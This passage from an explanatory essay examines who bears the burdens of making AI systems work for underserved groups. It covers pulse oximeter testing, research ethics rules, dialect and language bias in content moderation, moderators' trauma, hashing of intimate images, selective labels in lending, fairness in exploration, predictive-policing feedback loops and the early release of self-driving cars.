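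The argument assumes that the people who supply the data will get the product, which is often doubtful in poor countries. Browne and colleagues note that FDA-cleared oximeters remain expensive, that most home oximeters are cheap devices of variable accuracy, and that even hospitals in poorer countries lacked accurate ones during the pandemic. A dark-skinned volunteer in San Francisco may therefore improve a device that most of the world's dark-skinned patients will never use. Phones could spread the benefit more widely. An estimated 116 million of the Samsung phones that Browne and colleagues tested were in circulation in 2020. The phone met the accuracy standard of the time, but only three of the 12 participants had brown or black skin, and the researchers call for more testing on darker skin.

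This argument arose in medicine long before AI. In 1994 a trial showed that a long course of the drug AZT cut the transmission of HIV from mother to child by about two thirds. Researchers then tested shorter, cheaper courses in Africa and Asia, and gave some of the women a placebo. Critics said that nobody would have allowed such a trial in the United States, and that the women's communities had no guarantee of getting the drug afterwards. Defenders replied that the long course was far too expensive for those countries, so they most needed research on a cheaper one. Both sides accepted that benefit to the local population mattered, but they disagreed about how firmly anyone had to promise it.

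A trial in Kenya avoided part of this problem by testing an AI tool on the patients it was meant for. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, reported on a chat model that checked clinicians' decisions during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries, so the benefit to their health is less certain than the drop in errors. They will keep any benefit only if the clinics can go on paying for the tool.

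### From exclusion to inclusion

Modern American research ethics grew largely out of the Tuskegee syphilis study, which burdened one group without benefiting it. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld treatment even after penicillin became the standard cure. Congress responded by setting up a commission, which published the Belmont Report in 1979.

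The report rests on three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent. Beneficence requires researchers to reduce risks and weigh them against benefits. Justice requires researchers to choose subjects fairly, so they should not pick people for being easy to reach or manipulate, and should not draw heavily on groups unlikely to benefit from the results. Scanning homeless people's faces in exchange for $5 gift cards probably violated both of these requirements of justice.

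For some years the main way to protect vulnerable groups was to leave them out of medical research. In 1977, after drugs such as thalidomide had harmed children in the womb, the FDA advised companies to exclude most women who could become pregnant from early drug trials. Doctors then had to prescribe drugs with little evidence of how they worked in women. AIDS activists and women's health groups argued that exclusion was itself unjust because it denied people experimental treatment and knowledge about their own bodies.

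Congress largely accepted this in the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993. The act requires clinical research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to include women and members of minority groups. Large trials must be able to show whether a treatment works differently for them, and researchers may not cite cost as a reason to leave them out. The FDA withdrew its 1977 advice in the same year. The Belmont protections still applied, so researchers must also get participants' consent, limit their risk and have an independent board review the plan.

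### Which rules bind AI developers

Whether a developer has to follow these rules depends on who pays for the work and what kind of product it is.

| Rule | What it requires | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| FDA rules on human subjects | Consent and independent review | Anyone running a clinical study of a regulated device in the US, whoever pays |
| The Common Rule, a US regulation based on Belmont | Consent, independent review, limited risk and fair selection, with exceptions | Mainly research with federal funding |
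| 1993 act | Inclusion of women and minority groups | Clinical research with NIH funding |
| Belmont Report | The principles behind these rules | Nobody directly |
| FDA's 2025 oximeter draft | Enough volunteers of every skin tone | Nobody, even once final |

A company that tests an oximeter must therefore get its volunteers' consent, but no US law requires it to include as many dark-skinned people as the draft recommends. It may also test abroad. The FDA's conditions for accepting foreign data include consent and ethical review, but do not require the company to sell the device where the volunteers live.

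Much AI development falls outside even the binding rules. The Common Rule generally does not cover researchers who use existing records from which they can't readily identify anyone, so a developer can often train a skin classifier on old clinic photographs without asking the patients. A private company that trains a general chat model is usually outside all five rules, even if millions of people ask the model about their symptoms. Privacy law may still limit what data the company can use, but does not require it to share the benefit with the people in the data.

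When an independent board does review a project, under US regulations it is not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge among the risks of the research. In the earlier formula, this means the board examines R but not s. Leaving out s seldom matters for an oximeter, since a better reading helps the patient, but it would matter a great deal for the gender transition videos.

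## What does it take to repair content moderation for the people it fails?

Content moderation means deciding which posts a platform removes, hides or leaves up. The people it serves worst often see their harmless posts disappear while abuse aimed at them stays up. A more accurate system may protect them from threats, but unlike a more accurate oximeter, which helps almost anyone who wears it, it may also help a government find and delete what they write.

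To automate moderation, a platform pays people to label thousands of posts as acceptable or unacceptable. A classifier learns from these labels to score each new post. The platform removes posts that score above a threshold and may send borderline ones to human moderators. Many platforms now give a written policy to a large language model instead, and some companies monitor chatbot conversations the same way. A platform can change a written policy without collecting new training data, but it still needs labelled posts to check whether the model applies the policy correctly.

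### African American English

In 2019 two teams found that software for detecting offensive posts flagged African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, far more often than other English. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) tested a classifier trained on about 25,000 tweets labelled by crowdworkers. It wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white Americans.

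These figures may understate the gap, because the crowdworkers' labels were biased too. Sap and colleagues asked other crowdworkers, three quarters of them white, whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. They answered yes 42.5% of the time, but only 33.1% of the time when the instructions pointed out the dialect. If a crowdworker wrongly labels a tweet offensive and the classifier flags it, the flag counts as correct.

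Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on each of five datasets and ran them on tweets in language associated with Black or white Americans. One classifier labeled 17.3% of the tweets in language associated with Black Americans as offensive, compared with 6.5% of those in language associated with white Americans. They didn't check which tweets were offensive, so these are not error rates, but all five classifiers showed a bias against tweets in language associated with Black Americans.

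More tweets from Black users, labelled by the same crowdworkers, would have reinforced the classifiers' mistake. Better labels would help, but someone has to work out which tweets are in the dialect. Both teams used a model that estimates this from a tweet's words. Its developers built it from about 59 million tweets with location data, which they matched to census figures on the racial make-up of each neighbourhood. Davidson and colleagues used it to find users who wrote mostly in language associated with Black Americans, and gathered 1.1 million of their tweets. They did this to expose bias, but an employer or a police force could use the same method to guess which people are Black. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) notes that recognising dialect from writing is difficult and contested, so some of those guesses would be wrong.

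A change in training can reduce this risk. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) describes a classifier trained to detect abuse while hiding the writer's dialect from a second model. The second model tries to guess the dialect from the classifier's internal numbers, and the classifier learns to make those guesses fail. False alarms on African American English fell substantially, with little loss of overall performance. The developer still needs dialect labels for training, but the platform doesn't have to record how any user speaks.

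Recent filters still treat dialect differently, though not always by flagging it more. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 image requests in five dialects. They then ran both versions through filters meant to stop image generators from producing harmful pictures.

| | Standard American English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source filter: harmless requests flagged | 15.6% | 32.4% |
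| Open-source filter: harmful requests caught | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| OpenAI's filter: harmless requests flagged | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's filter: harmful requests caught | 30.0% | 26.9% |

The open-source filter seems to treat the dialect itself as a sign of harm, so it flags more of both the harmless and the harmful requests when they are in dialect. OpenAI's filter almost never flags a harmless request in either version, but it misses slightly more harmful ones in dialect.

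Kim and colleagues also retrained the type of model behind the open-source filter. When all the training requests were in standard English, the false alarm rate for dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. When about 40 of the 4,150 requests (1%) were in dialect, the difference fell to about 0.1 points. This suggests that a repair may require very little from dialect speakers. Here it required nothing from them, because GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect examples. But GPT-5.4 also wrote the test, so the filter may have learned to handle imitated dialect, with spellings such as "da window", better than what dialect speakers write.

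Slurs that a community has reclaimed are harder to moderate, because their meaning depends on who is speaking and to whom. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and an older classifier on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. For the n-word, nearly every system agreed with them less often than it would have by chance. Most of the models date from around 2024, so newer ones may do better.

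Chance and Chang then told one model, Google's ShieldGemma, that reclaimed language was allowed. The average rule-violation score it gave, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model had mostly become more lenient, so the community would have more freedom to speak but less protection from abuse. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that five commercial tools also flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech, and missed hatred expressed without obvious slurs.

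Biased filters can also remove the text that would help to repair them. Developers use toxicity filters to clean the text on which they train language models. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), these filters discard a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. The models that score a chatbot's answers during training are also 4% less accurate on this dialect on average, according to *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025). If developers kept the harmless text that filters now discard, they could train their models on more of the dialect without collecting more text.

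### Languages with little training data

Speakers of many languages have more to fear from abuse that moderators miss. In autumn 2021, Facebook posts identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in Ethiopia, as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was then at war with the government. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. His son and others are suing Meta, Facebook's owner, in Kenya, alleging that its algorithms amplified hateful posts during the war. The case was due back in court on 12 November 2026, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026).

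Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both errors in eleven languages. They tested five systems on harmless statements that resemble hate speech and on hateful statements without slurs or swearing, so the error rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary posts. The table shows three of the systems. The first is a list of offensive words, and the other two are recent AI models built to screen requests to chatbots.

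| | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list: harmless flagged | 53% | 4% | 0% |
| Word list: hateful missed | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | 26% | 29% | 20% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful missed | 9% | 63% | 77% |
| PolyGuard: harmless flagged | 61% | 69% | 57% |
| PolyGuard: hateful missed | 1% | 16% | 40% |

The word list gives Hindi speakers no protection, but an audit that counted only false alarms would conclude that it treats them best. PolyGuard misses far less hate than Qwen3Guard, but flags more than twice as many harmless statements. Adjusting the threshold would mostly reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Given a hateful and a harmless statement in Arabic, PolyGuard scores the hateful one higher only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

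PolyGuard's training data already included Arabic and Hindi, so adding a language to the data isn't enough. Sabadin and colleagues note that the training data for such models relies heavily on machine translation from English. They recommend that native speakers write or check the test examples. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds safety systems, so they have a commercial interest in finding existing tools inadequate. However, they used public tests and openly available models.

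More data from a language's speakers could protect them, but it could also help a state censor them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) reports the group's survey of 562 frequent social media users, 41% of whom said a platform had removed or restricted their posts. The share ranged from 22% in the Kiswahili group to 58% in the Tamil group. The survey can't show how many of these removals were mistakes, but Tamil users most often said the platform wanted to silence their opinions.

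Some people in the Andes posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often didn't moderate Quechua. Poor moderation gave them some protection, much as Hassein argued that poor face recognition does for Black people. But it also left abusive posts online. Former Quechua moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they sometimes couldn't act on harmful posts because the rules were in Spanish and had no equivalent for the Quechua terms.

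Governments may be the ones asking for better moderation. A policy lead at a US platform said the company considered tailoring enforcement to a particular language only in a crisis or under government pressure. TikTok adapts some rules to each country, so it lets Kenyans but not Tanzanians post about khat, a stimulant plant. Elswah and colleagues warn that this approach can suppress posts about women's rights or gay people where these offend national norms.

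Thakur reports in *New CDT research report* that speakers of Maghrebi Arabic disguise words to get past moderation software, partly because they fear political censorship. Training a model on these disguises would help it catch harassers who use them, but it would also expose political critics. Language models make this problem worse. Once a model handles a dialect well, its operator can switch it from looking for threats to looking for criticism of the government by rewriting a few sentences of its policy, so the harm from exposure depends more on who writes the policy than on the data.

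Platforms could make some repairs without more data. Tamil users complained that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because rules written in the United States didn't list caste as a protected characteristic. Adding it would place no burden on Tamil speakers. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with about three million users, relies less on automation and assigns moderators to posts from their own country. This probably reduces misunderstandings, but the platform also follows each country's laws, so it offers limited protection from a state that bans dissent.

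Local researchers have already built datasets in these languages with help from students and friends, but feel that technology companies ignore them. If communities controlled such data, they could refuse to sell it to buyers they distrusted. A government could still pressure a platform that had bought the data, though, and no design change has removed this conflict.

### The people who read the worst material

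Someone has to read or watch abusive material before software can learn to recognise it. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya to label passages describing child abuse, murder and torture, so that it could build a filter for ChatGPT. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, paid them between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. A few dozen people in Nairobi suffered most of the psychological harm involved in making ChatGPT less offensive for users around the world.

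Sama also did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). The workers and the people they protected overlapped more in this case. A company needs people who speak an African language to moderate posts in it, so the speakers whom the software serves worst also have to read more of the posts themselves.

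Moderators in the Center for Democracy and Technology's study said they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. In an eight-hour shift with an hour's break, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds for each. Some who needed time to recover from a disturbing video had to take it out of their daily break. Many had answered advertisements for customer service or data work, and learned what the job was only during training.

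In 2024 a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, and judged most of the cases severe. All were suing Meta and Sama, so the diagnoses don't show how common the disorder is among moderators. Some had fled wars in neighbouring countries, which makes it harder to say how much of the illness the job caused.

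Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, but in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed the moderators' cases to proceed. The main question is whether a company is responsible for people who do its work but were never formally its employees. That question was still in dispute in November 2026, when the human rights group The Oversight Lab called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports another suit, in which 30 former moderators are seeking about $28 million.

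Workers who bring such claims may worry that the companies will move the jobs elsewhere. Sama announced in 2023 that it would stop moderating content. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that the company was cutting those jobs after losing a later contract with Meta. That contract was probably for other work, but the layoffs show how many of Sama's Nairobi jobs depended on one client.

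Money could reduce much of this harm. A company can tell applicants what the job involves, pay them more, limit the hours they spend on the worst material and provide independent counselling. Software can blur images or mute sound until a worker needs the detail. These measures need not make the classifier less accurate, and shorter, calmer shifts might improve the labels.

Language models can also take over some of the labelling, especially in English, where they already do it well. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, the systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested could barely tell hateful statements from harmless ones, so they can't replace native speakers. Automation may therefore spare English-speaking moderators first and leave speakers of languages that models handle poorly doing the work for longest.

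### Fingerprints in place of intimate pictures

A design change removed most of the burden on victims trying to stop an intimate picture from spreading. A platform needs some way to recognise the picture, and at first the victim had to hand it over.

In November 2017 Facebook began a pilot with Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator. People who feared that someone would post an intimate picture of them filled in a form and sent the picture to themselves on Facebook Messenger. A trained employee looked at it and made a digital fingerprint, which Facebook used to block copies. Facebook wanted a person to check each picture so that nobody could use the service to block ordinary photographs. Victims had good reason to hesitate, because they had to let a stranger at Facebook see a picture they wanted to keep private.

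StopNCII, which the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline launched with Meta in 2021, makes the fingerprint on the person's phone or computer, so the picture never leaves the device. For photographs it uses PDQ, an open-source method from Facebook that reduces a picture to a pattern of 256 ones and zeros. Resizing or compressing a picture usually changes only a few of these, so a platform can treat two pictures as copies if their patterns differ in no more than about 31 places.

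Participating platforms compare new uploads with the list of fingerprints and can check any that match. Suppose 1,000 people register one picture each, and someone later tries to post 50 of them. Under the 2017 design, Facebook's staff would have looked at all 1,000. With StopNCII, platforms need to look at no more than the 50 that someone tried to post. Victims get nearly the same protection while giving up much less privacy.

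Some weaknesses remain. The victim needs a copy of the picture, heavy editing can defeat the match, and a website that doesn't take part won't block anything. In 2024, Sophie Hawkes and colleagues showed that generative AI can reconstruct an approximate version of a picture from this kind of fingerprint. They recommended more secure matching, so that a leaked list of fingerprints would reveal less.

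Fingerprints also help people find child abuse images without looking at them. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of pictures that developers had used to train image generators. He compared the pictures with fingerprints of known abuse images, and child protection organisations confirmed more than 1,000 matches. The list's creators later published a version without the links these organisations had identified. But fingerprints can find only copies of known images. A classifier that recognises new ones usually has to learn from real abuse images, and developers can't ask permission from the many victims police have never identified.

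### Testing whether a model can make abuse images

Image generators can produce new abuse images, so developers need to know whether a model can do this before they release it. In the UK, testing for this could be a crime, because the law forbids making or possessing such images and had no exception for safety testing. In November 2025 the government proposed an exception in its Crime and Policing Bill. The exception would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test whether models can produce child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images of people who haven't consented.

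The Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that finds and removes abuse images, supported the change. It had received 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. The children's charity NSPCC also welcomed the testing but said it should be compulsory. Otherwise, developers who would rather not know what their model can do may not test it.

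Survivors have reasons both to want this testing and to fear it. In a 2017 survey of 150 survivors by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% worried that someone who had seen images of their abuse would recognise them. Offenders have since trained image generators on pictures of known victims to make new images of them. Testing could help stop products that make this easier. But a model that has learned from abuse images might reproduce a real survivor's face during a test, and the survivor would probably never know. Testers may have to look at what the model produces, so they face some of the same risks as moderators. The government said it would bring in experts to design safeguards against leaks and protect testers' wellbeing.

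Good design can reduce both burdens. Software could check the output and delete it at once, so that people saw only the few pictures it couldn't classify. In 2024 the child protection group Thorn and several AI companies also agreed on principles for preventing the problem earlier, including removing abuse images from training data and keeping pictures of children separate from adult sexual content. A model trained this way should be less able to combine the two. This requires nothing more from survivors, but it can't fix models that people have already downloaded and can retrain at home.

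## Must a system be used on people before it can be made safe?

Developers can test an image generator before they release it, but a bank can't check whether its lending software is wrong about the people it refuses unless it lends to some of them, because someone who never got a loan can neither repay it nor default. Some of these borrowers will default, which will harm them as well as the bank.

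### Mistakes about people the system turned away

Researchers call it the *selective labels* problem when records contain outcomes only for people selected by an earlier decision. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss a court date only if the judge releases them. Similarly, doctors mostly learn whether patients have a disease by testing the ones they are worried about. A doctor may order a test for a reason the records don't show, such as the patient looking unwell. Untested patients with the same recorded symptoms are then probably healthier than the tested ones, so software that learns from the tested patients may be wrong about the rest.

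A hypothetical bank earns £200 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses £600 on each default, so it breaks even when a quarter of borrowers default. It has never lent to people without a credit history because its software predicts that 30% of them would default. The true rate is 20%, so lending to them would earn the bank an average of £40 per loan. The bank's records show every borrower who defaulted, but not that four in five of these refused applicants would have repaid.

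If the bank lends to a random sample of the group, the number of loans it needs is

**n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²**

where p is the default rate, m is the margin of error and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. Estimating a 20% default rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 246 loans, of which about 49 end in default. The resulting range of 15% to 25% is just narrow enough to show that the bank would not lose money by lending to the group. Halving the margin takes four times as many loans, about 984, and about 197 defaults.

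The bank would make about £10,000 from the smaller trial, earning about £39,400 from the borrowers who repaid and losing about £29,400 on those who defaulted. But the 49 defaulters could face debt collectors and a damaged credit record, which can make it harder to rent a home. There are four repaid loans for every default, so the group would be worse off overall if a default hurts a borrower more than four times as much as a repaid loan helps one, even though the bank profits.

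The trial needs about the same number of loans whatever the size of the group, so it places a heavier burden on small groups. It involves about one in 400 applicants without a credit history if 100,000 of them apply each year, but one in four if only 1,000 apply.

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the few people in it who resemble the missing ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) discusses why such corrections often fail here. If the bank has never lent to anyone without a credit history, its records contain nobody to give more weight to. The paper proposes filling in missing outcomes from experts' past decisions where those decisions were consistent. If every loan officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, for example, the developer can treat such applicants as likely defaulters. This requires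 no risky loans, but it works only if the officers agree because of their expertise and not because of a shared prejudice, which the software would also learn.

Researchers can also estimate some of the missing outcomes by comparing decision-makers. Where courts assign cases more or less at random, they can use the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. This adds no risk, but it can't show how defendants whom every judge detains would have behaved. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* combines observed outcomes with predictions of the missing ones, and proves that simpler fixes don't guarantee fairness. These methods may shrink the trial that the bank needs, but if it has refused everyone in a group, it can test its guess about the group only by lending to some of its members.

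### Who pays for exploration

*Exploration* means using a system on people partly to learn how well it works on them. Researchers measure the resulting loss as *regret*, the difference between the results people got and those they would have got if the system had always chosen the best option available to them.

In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) prove that one group's presence can increase another group's regret. They imagine software that directs drivers over one of two bridges. Majority drivers, who can reach only the top bridge, make 950,000 of a million trips. Minority drivers make the other 50,000. On 47,500 of those, the driver can reach only the bottom bridge, and on 2,500 the driver can reach both. The software can choose the wrong bridge only on these 2,500 trips.

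The software uses a standard rule that scores each option by the best result it could plausibly have, which favours options with little data. When everyone uses the software, it has plenty of data on the top bridge, so it tends to send the 2,500 over the bottom one. If only the minority used it, it would have more data on the bottom bridge and would tend to send them over the top one. So the majority's presence hurts the minority if the top bridge is better and helps them if the bottom bridge is better.

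Raghavan and colleagues set the difference in quality between the bridges at 1/√T, where T is the number of trips. If the top bridge is better, the minority's expected regret grows at least in proportion to √T when everyone uses the software, but stays below a fixed limit when only the minority does. If the bottom bridge is better, the reverse is true. They also prove that if each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, the minority's expected regret grows at least in proportion to √T under any algorithm. So no algorithm can always do nearly as well for the minority as the better of the two arrangements.

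The harm in this example is small. With a million trips, the bridges differ by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so sending all 2,500 drivers the wrong way would lose them 2.5 units in total. With 100 million trips, the total loss would be 25 units. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) calls the example "somewhat pathological" because the bridges become more alike as the number of trips grows. Baek and Farias say that if the difference stays fixed while the number of trips grows without limit, no group is worse off in the long run because of another's presence. But the short run still matters, because a hospital or bank has a limited number of patients or customers.

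Baek and Farias find a different unfairness that persists in the long run. Suppose two groups of patients could take a new drug that is worse than the one each group already uses, but nobody knows this yet. Group B's existing drug is better than group A's, so a patient who tries the new one loses 3 units of health in group B and 1 in group A. In Baek and Farias's model, a difference three times as large takes one ninth as many trials to detect. Suppose group A needs 180 trials to rule out the new drug, group B needs 20, and both groups learn from a trial on either.

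| | Group A's loss | Group B's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Smallest total loss | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The total loss is smallest if group A does all 180 trials. Group B then learns from those trials without losing anything, while group A loses as much as it would have alone. Baek and Farias prove that, in their basic model, if one group's best option is worse than every other group's, any policy that minimises total regret in the long run leaves that group no better off than if it had learned alone. Minimising the total loss therefore means experimenting on the people with the least to lose, who in medicine are often those who already get the worst care.

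Their remedy is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the groups' gains compared with learning alone. In the example, group B does 10 of the trials, which saves group A 10 units and still leaves group B with a saving of 30. The total saving falls from 60 to 40. Baek and Farias prove that, with G groups, the fair policy keeps at least on the order of 1/√G of the largest possible saving.

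The total loss from sharing regret fairly can be much smaller in practice. Baek and Farias used past records of 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between people, to calculate how the regret from learning the right doses would fall on three racial groups. One group's regret was 78.6 units when it learned alone. The policy with the least total regret reduced this by only 7.6 units, while the fair policy reduced it by 24.6. Under the fair policy, the total reduction across all three groups was 0.8% smaller, though another group lost more than a quarter of its reduction. Because the results were calculated from records, no patient took a dose that the algorithm had chosen.

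The drug example assumes that the new drug works equally well in both groups. But developers often need to test a system on the affected group because it may work differently for them. In that case, trials on other people can't replace trials on that group, so a fairer division is harder to achieve. Even a fair division between groups doesn't give the individual patient a choice.

Sometimes exploration is unnecessary. A *greedy* algorithm always gives each person the option that currently looks best for them, so it never experiments on anyone. It can get stuck on a poor option, but Raghavan and colleagues prove that if people's circumstances vary enough at random, it does nearly as well for the minority as any algorithm could. The variety provides the information that experiments would otherwise supply. But variety can't help the bank in the lending example, because refusing people produces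 no outcomes to learn from, no matter how varied they are.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

The bank has no data on the people it refuses, but police software can have the opposite problem of gathering more data about districts that officers already patrol heavily. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies PredPol, software that police in Los Angeles and other US cities were then using to decide where to patrol. PredPol learned from recorded crimes, including those that officers discovered because the software had sent them to a district.

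Ensign and colleagues model this with an urn of coloured balls:

1. The urn starts with red balls for district A and black balls for district B, which represent past crime records.
2. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, send an officer to the matching district and put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.
4. They repeat this the next day with the updated urn.

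If both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, district A will keep getting 60% of patrols on average. Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the result worse. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B, district B's share of patrols eventually approaches 100%.

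Ensign and colleagues also tried the model with data from Oakland, California. Police had recorded 609 incidents in one district and 7 in another, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimates of drug use from public health data implied 3.69 and 2.36 drug incidents a day, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. Patrols in proportion to these estimates would have gone to the first district 61% of the time, but in the simulation almost all of them ended up there. Adding crimes that residents reported made the error smaller but didn't remove it.

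The correction is to draw a second ball after an officer discovers a crime, and add a new ball only if the two colours differ. This discards most of the records from districts that officers visit often. Suppose officers spend 90 of 100 days in district A and 10 in district B, and find a crime on half of their visits to each. They discover 45 crimes in A and 5 in B. The police then keep 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves an average of 4.5 from each and matches the equal crime rates. In simulations, the correction brought both the urn and PredPol's prediction model close to the estimated crime rates, though PredPol's predictions still varied a lot.

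This repair requires no more data from the people police already watch most. But it assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail otherwise. For example, if officers search people more readily in district A, they will find more drugs per visit there even if drug use is the same in both districts. Police must also keep visiting district B, because a district without patrols produces no discoveries to correct. If patrols harm residents by stopping innocent people, an accurate crime estimate reduces this harm only where it leads to fewer patrols.

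### The case for releasing self-driving cars early

The best-known argument for using an imperfect system to improve it concerns self-driving cars. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US policy research organisation, use a model to compare two futures for American roads.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
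| Safety at release | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Releasing self-driving cars early could save about half a million more lives than waiting until they are safer. Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios, and early release saved more lives in the long run in all of them. They reason that the cars improve mainly by driving in varied conditions, so keeping them off the road loses the lives they would save now and delays the improvements that would save more later.

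The model can't test whether the cars improve this way. RAND explains that users enter how quickly the cars spread and become safer, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. If simulation, closed tracks and trained safety drivers could make the cars nearly perfect by 2028 instead of 2040, far fewer people would die because of the delay. Kalra also warned that a crash could cause a backlash that halted the whole industry, and thought the right time for release was probably between the two scenarios. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse ran a self-driving company at the time and said this had no influence on the work.

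The model also doesn't account for who is killed. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical in which self-driving cars reduce annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child hit by a speeding car on a school crossing. A count of lives saved would show a gain of 30,000, even though far more children would die on crossings than before. Unlike passengers, people crossing the road can't choose whether to encounter a self-driving car.

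So far, pedestrians seem to have benefited. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes that injured cyclists were 86% lower than expected, and crashes that seriously injured or killed anyone were 95% lower. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal government. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) also reports that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles.

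Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars being empty and has little to do with better driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) finds that about half of the driverless cars in reported crashes had no passengers, which accounts for roughly 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Empty cars don't explain the reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians, or the 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes that a 2026 study by a US insurers' institute found for Waymo.

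These figures can't yet confirm RAND's estimate of lives saved. Human drivers in the United States have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so about three deaths would be normal over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. That is too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo's results also don't show that other companies' cars are safe, and Jang notes that only a few operators publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The pedestrian figure covers all ages, so it can't show whether children near school buses are safer.

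The data also gives little support to the idea that wide use made the cars safe. Jang cites a study of 7.1 million driverless Waymo miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. After 38 times that distance, Waymo's figure is 82%. The comparison is rough, because Waymo has since entered new areas and the method for estimating human crash rates has changed. But Waymo's cars were apparently far more than 10% safer than human drivers early on, so most of the improvement probably came before they carried many passengers. Waymo released them gradually, a few cities at a time, which is closer to Kalra's middle course than to either scenario.

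### Judging a launch as an experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) argues that introducing a technology with little operating experience is an experiment on society. Early on, people can still change the technology but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel therefore recommends introducing it gradually and learning from the results, subject to 16 conditions derived from the principles of medical ethics.

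| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
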